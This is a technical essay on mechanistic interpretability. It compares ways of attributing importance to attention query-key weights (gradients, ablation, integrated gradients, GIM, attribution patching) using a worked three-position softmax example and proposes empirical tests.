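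In the sample, the total effect of the helpful weights is about 13 times as large as that of the harmful ones. The top 2.4% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping 2.4% of the weights would leave about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, the most effective weights in every family were all helpful. The most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one in its family. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and no threshold separated them. The QK weights followed the same pattern, although they were generally less effective and less helpful than weights that add directly to logits.

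The model was still improving when Turner and colleagues stopped training it, so the balance between helpful and harmful weights might differ in a fully trained one. Each weight in the sample was also measured with all the others in place, so weights that can replace each other may look unhelpful.

Arora and colleagues raise this objection to the toy-model work. They rebuilt the more complex toy network of Olah and colleagues, with one change to make it behave as described, and ranked its virtual weights by several methods. They kept the top-ranked weights and set the rest to zero. Their method, MAttr, which learns a ranking by removing many weights together, did best. It found sets of weights that gave a lower loss than the complete network. MAttr and a method based on averaged gradients identified the important weights much better than ERA or TWERA.

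That result supports testing weights together, but the comparison didn't include the effectiveness score. The toy network also has no attention heads, so it can't show whether a learned ranking would handle competition between positions better.

### Cost and scale

Measuring effectiveness takes little compute in a one-layer model. For weights that add directly to logits, the average over the data doesn't involve the weight, so one pass through the text is enough to measure all of them. Turner and colleagues scored all six families this way on 537 million tokens.

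Exact helpfulness takes much more computation to measure. The closed formula covers the three families that add to logits, but the other three contain about 210 million weights, and each must be ablated separately over a large body of text. This is why Turner and colleagues relied on samples, even for a model this small.

Both scores are harder to use in larger models. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have 100 trillion possible pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that large models may eventually need billions of features. In a deep model, most weights also act through many later heads and MLPs, which makes their effect on the logits harder to estimate. Turner and colleagues therefore still see a use for scores that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

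They doubt that a better score would make their own model much sparser, because so many of its weights are helpful. They would rather look for different units to describe the model. If 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 begin them, a table of tokens needs a million weights to record that the second kind follows the first, but a table of token types might need only one.

Other researchers split a model's original parameters into simpler components. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one such method, which divides about 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 components. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether this separates useful connections from interference when the right answer is known. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between such components.

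Better units would leave fewer QK weights to interpret, but several of those weights could still raise the scores of different tokens in the same text. An average over the training data doesn't show which of these tokens gets the attention in a particular text. Even with a sparse set of helpful weights, Turner and colleagues write, "we would still need to contend with competition effects through the softmax nonlinearities".

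## Where the views disagree: one small head scored by each method

Consider a head with three source positions whose attention scores are 4, 4 and 0. Full attention to position 1 or 2 would add 1 to some logit, and full attention to position 3 would add nothing. Positions 1 and 2 might hold two words that support the same prediction, and position 3 might be an attention sink. Edin and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a head whose attention probabilities are exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In this example, position 3 gets a little attention so that small effects don't vanish entirely.

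Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the softmax denominator is 54.6 + 54.6 + 1 = 110.2. The attention probabilities are 0.4955, 0.4955 and 0.0091, and the output is 0.991. Each method measures how much the score of position 1 matters.

### The calculations

With the attention pattern held fixed, position 1 contributes its attention probability times its value, 0.4955 × 1 = 0.4955. Position 2 contributes the same amount, and the two contributions add up to the output. A QK attribution would then split each score of 4 into contributions from feature pairs, but it would not show that the two scores compete.

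The gradient for the score of position 1 is

A₁(v₁ − v_mean) = 0.4955 × (1 − 0.9909) = 0.0045

This is about 110 times smaller than the fixed-pattern share, because raising one score mostly takes attention from a position with the same value.

GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before it computes this gradient. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 then give attention probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, so the gradient becomes 0.468 × 0.063 = 0.030. An exact derivative of the flattened softmax would also include a factor of 1/2, which gives 0.015. Edin and colleagues mention this factor in their derivation, but their pseudocode only recomputes the softmax and uses it for the gradients. Including the factor halves the credit for routes through queries and keys relative to routes through values, but doesn't change the ranking of scores within a head.

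Removal, which requires no gradient, sets the score of position 1 to zero and changes the output to (1 + 54.6)/(1 + 54.6 + 1) = 0.982, a fall of 0.0086. The query-key correction in AtP* gives the same fall. Setting both scores to zero spreads attention evenly and lowers the output to 2/3. This fall of 0.324 is about 19 times the sum of the falls from zeroing each score alone.

Multiplying each gradient by the score of 4 gives an estimate of these falls. The ordinary gradient gives 0.018 for one score, twice the true fall, and 0.036 for both, a ninth of the true fall. With a temperature of 2, the estimate for both is 0.24, or 0.12 with the extra factor. Without that factor, a temperature of about 2.45 would match the joint fall, and a very high temperature would give 0.89. Raising the temperature can bring the estimate closer to the effect of removing both scores here, but how close depends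 on the temperature chosen.

Integrated gradients start with all scores at zero, where the output is 2/3, and move them together to 4, 4 and 0. This raises the output by 0.324. Positions 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each gets half of the rise, 0.162, and position 3 gets nothing because its score never changes.

ACC++ applies the same technique to the attention probability of position 1, which rises from 0.333 to 0.495. Let u be the shared score of positions 1 and 2 as it grows from 0 to 4. Both then have an attention probability of A(u) = eᵘ/(2eᵘ + 1), and the attributions are

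score of position 1: ∫₀⁴ A(1 − A) du = 1.802 − 0.820 = +0.982

score of position 2: −∫₀⁴ A² du = −0.820

The attributions of the two scores, 0.982 for position 1 and −0.820 for its competitor, add up to the rise of 0.162. The attribution of 0.982 is nearly twice the attention probability it explains, because the score of position 1 also offsets the growing score of its competitor. Removing the score of position 1 alone lowers its attention probability by 0.478. If one upstream component had supplied both scores, its attribution would be 0.162.

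The complete ACC++ method would not trace this attention. With three sources, its threshold is between 0.5 and 0.83, depending on the constant, and 0.495 is below that range. Adding a fourth position that attracts no attention would reduce the lower threshold to 0.375, and the search would go ahead at that threshold.

| Method | What it measures | Result for position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Share of the output | 0.495 |
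| Gradient | Slope of the output | 0.0045 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | Slope with flattened attention | 0.030 (0.015 with the factor 1/2) |
| Removing one score | Fall in the output | 0.0086 |
| Removing both scores | Fall in the output | 0.324 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise in the output | 0.162 |
| Integrated gradients, as in ACC++ | Share of the rise in attention to position 1 | 0.982 |

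### The same weights in other texts

Now suppose position 2 is absent. The scores are 4 and 0, the values are 1 and 0, and the output is 0.982. Setting the score of 4 to zero lowers the output by 0.482, to 0.5. This is 56 times the effect it had when position 2 was present, although the weights behind position 1 haven't changed.

An average over data depends on how often the two words occur together. If they do so in 90% of contexts, the average fall is

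0.9 × 0.0086 + 0.1 × 0.482 = 0.056

If they do so in only 10% of contexts, it is 0.435. These numbers illustrate Shlegeris's objection that the same score and value can have very different importance in two bodies of text.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures effectiveness by squaring each effect before averaging. If the output is a logit and its token always has a probability of 0.5, the weight's effectiveness is about 0.003 nats when the words occur together in 90% of contexts and 0.026 nats when they occur together in 10%. In the 90% case, more than 99% of the total comes from the contexts without position 2.

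If positions 1 and 2 hold the same token, deleting its QK weight removes both scores. The formula's error for repeated tokens is then much larger than in the earlier "Sally" example. The squares of the falls from removing each score alone add up to 0.00015, but the square of the fall from removing both together is 0.105, about 700 times as large.

### Comparing predictions with measured effects

No published study appears to have tested every method in the table by making the same edits in one model and comparing each method's predictions with the measured effects. The closest is *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which compares several estimates, including attribution patching, integrated gradients and GIM, with the measured effects of activation patching. Its tests cover five model families, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

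Zhang and Wang also propose a correction. Attribution patching follows the slope of the result at the starting point, so its largest omission is usually the curvature:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change to the component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the result. The correction for one component takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. For large changes, the method applies the correction in several smaller steps. With five steps, it reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the hardest setting among the smaller models, it was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the compute.

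Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, which flags components that need correcting. This score would miss the error in the small head. When one attention score of 4 is removed, the reliability score is only 0.018, which would imply an error of about 2%. The first-order estimate is also 0.018, but the true fall is 0.0086, so the actual error is about half of the estimate. The reliability score fails because position 1 has an attention probability close to 0.5, where the curve is almost straight, but the removal is large enough to reach the flat part. Zhang and Wang's error bound allows for this because it includes a remainder that grows with the cube of the change. Applying their correction in four steps gives 0.0087, close to the true 0.0086.

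Zhang and Wang's comparison covers only some of the issues in the small head. They patch whole components, such as heads and neurons, instead of deleting QK weights, and they patch one at a time. They leave out the cross terms that a joint patch adds for each pair of components, because the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. Patching one component at a time also puts GIM at a disadvantage. In the small head, GIM's softmax gradient estimates a fall of 0.12 for one score. That is about 14 times the single fall but much closer to an equal share of the joint fall, which GIM is designed to estimate. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that methods have different goals, and list accurate estimates, feature interactions and faithful circuits separately.

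### Is competition a small correction?

Freezing attention patterns causes little error if attention would hardly have moved. Suppose one feature at position 1 supplies both its score of 4 and its value of 1. The fixed-pattern method predicts that removing the feature lowers the output by 0.495. This is 19 times too high, because position 2 takes over nearly all of the attention and the output actually falls by only 0.026. In a text where position 2 is absent, the method correctly predicts a fall of 0.982.

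Some evidence from trained models suggests that the correction is often small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that when a model's whole internal state at one point was replaced with the state from another run, freezing the attention probabilities preserved 0.90 of the effect. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. In that study, freezing all attention scores reduced the performance of refusal steering vectors by only 8.83%.

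When an intervention swaps only a learned part of the state, however, the same paper finds that some of the effect goes outside the route being tested, largely through the attention probabilities at the position where the model produces its answer. This is consistent with how the small head behaves. A source with a small attention probability α needs its score to rise by about log(1/α) before it receives much attention. For position 3, a rise of that size is 4.7, which gives it half of the attention and cuts the output from 0.991 to 0.498, while the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.04. A learned direction can produce a change this large where replacing the whole state does not.

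These figures describe changes to a model's state, which can act through both the QK and OV circuits. Deleting a QK weight acts only through attention, so freezing that head's attention pattern removes the whole effect. The figure of 0.90 therefore supports using frozen patterns to study what information a model moves, but it doesn't show that QK weights have little effect. When Kamath and colleagues changed only the QK input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name.

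Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the response of the rest of the network, and that corrections based on local curvature miss it. They found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.04). Their result doesn't show how much of the error comes from softmax competition, because the local curvature they describe is that of an MLP neuron's activation function, and the rest of the network includes the softmaxes of later heads.

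A better test would remove many individual features from one model, once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. The researchers would need to report the distribution of differences, because an average of 0.90 could hide a minority of features whose frozen predictions are badly wrong. They could also compare texts where the competing positions carry similar content with texts where they don't. If the frozen and free results were close for nearly all features in both groups of texts, competition could reasonably count as a small correction for that model. QK weights would need a separate test that measures how each deletion affects the logits.

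### One removal or several?

In the small head, the correct prediction is 0.0086 for an edit that changes one score and 0.324 for an edit that changes both. The practical disagreement is about how often the edits researchers care about change several competing scores together.

Edin and colleagues provide evidence that scores interact often enough for the interactions to be found. They tested groups of three competing scores as well as pairs, and the temperature-adjusted gradient again approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient or the sum of single removals did. Their findings also held when they made the criterion for similar values stricter or looser. But all of these experiments start from scores that can compensate for each other, so they don't show how often one weight or upstream component changes several such scores.

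Another of their experiments compares single and joint estimates more directly. They ranked internal states separately at each layer of three models, using GIM, EAP-IG, edge attribution patching and the softmax correction from AtP*. GIM did significantly better than the others in early layers, while EAP-IG had a slight advantage in middle and late layers. This fits the idea that changes in early layers reach many scores. However, the comparison uses all three of GIM's changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax change. They also measured success by removing many states together, which favours methods that estimate joint effects.

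Gong and colleagues compare single and conditional removal for whole heads. They use AtP* without its query-key correction, because that correction applies before the softmax and they score the heads' outputs, which come after it. One of their controls is to recompute the gradient after removing the primary heads, to test whether that alone reveals the backups. A test on attention scores could usefully follow the same approach by removing one score, recomputing the others' effects, and checking which become large.

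Estimating joint effects from curvature would be less reliable than recomputing the softmax, which gives the exact answer if the researcher knows which scores will change. In the small head, including the cross term that Zhang and Wang leave out would raise the estimated joint fall from about 0.035 to 0.107, still only a third of the true value.

To decide between the methods, researchers could delete a sample of QK weights from a one-layer model, record every score that changes, and compare the measured change in the logits with both the single and joint predictions. In a deeper model, they could remove one component's output and do the same for the heads that read it. Single removal would be the better default if most edits changed only one of a group of interchangeable scores, while GIM's assumption would be closer to the truth if most changed several. The answer could differ between early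 and late layers, or between weights for repeated words and weights for position.

### One prompt or all the data?

When the two words occur together in 90% of contexts, the average fall is 0.056, which is 6.5 times the usual fall of 0.0086 and about a ninth of the 0.482 fall when position 2 is absent, so it doesn't describe any single context. The average also depends on how often the words occur together. In text where they do so only 10% of the time, it is 0.435, nearly eight times as large. A result from a single prompt is no more reliable, since a researcher who happened to choose a text with both words would conclude that the score of position 1 hardly matters.

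The effects of real weights vary similarly, even between batches of 16,384 tokens. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, removing a weight that clearly helps on average typically raises the loss on some batches and lowers it on others.

Franco and colleagues find that differences between prompts follow patterns. In mGPT, circuits for the same task were more alike in more closely related languages. The distance between circuits correlated with differences in syntax at 0.83 and with distance in language families at 0.88. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. The four languages give only six pairs, so Franco and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If it holds up, researchers may be able to use one explanation for a group of similar prompts instead of a separate one for each.

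Guided-AP, another method Zhang and Wang describe, relies on some regularity of this kind. It measures a few effects exactly, uses them to learn attribution patching's systematic errors, and corrects other estimates, including some on other prompts. Zhang and Wang also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found attribution patching unstable when prompts or settings vary. Errors could be regular among similar prompts and still differ greatly between groups of prompts.

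For the small head, a short conditional rule does better than an average or a single prompt. The rule is that removing the score of position 1 lowers the output by 0.0086 if position 2 is present and by 0.482 if it isn't. Anyone who knows how often the words occur together in a body of text can use this rule to calculate the average for that text. A real head has many more possible competitors, so the rule might become too long to be useful.

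Researchers could test this by measuring the effects of QK deletions on one collection of texts, then using those measurements to predict the effects of the same deletions on another. They would compare predictions from the overall average, from the most similar single prompt, and from rules based on the main competitors. The second collection should include unusual combinations, such as news articles that quote computer code, to address Olah's concern about unfamiliar inputs. If a few rules predicted nearly all of the effects, including those on the unusual texts, they would summarize the weight better than its average does. If the number of rules kept growing with the number of texts, researchers would still need to explain individual prompts.
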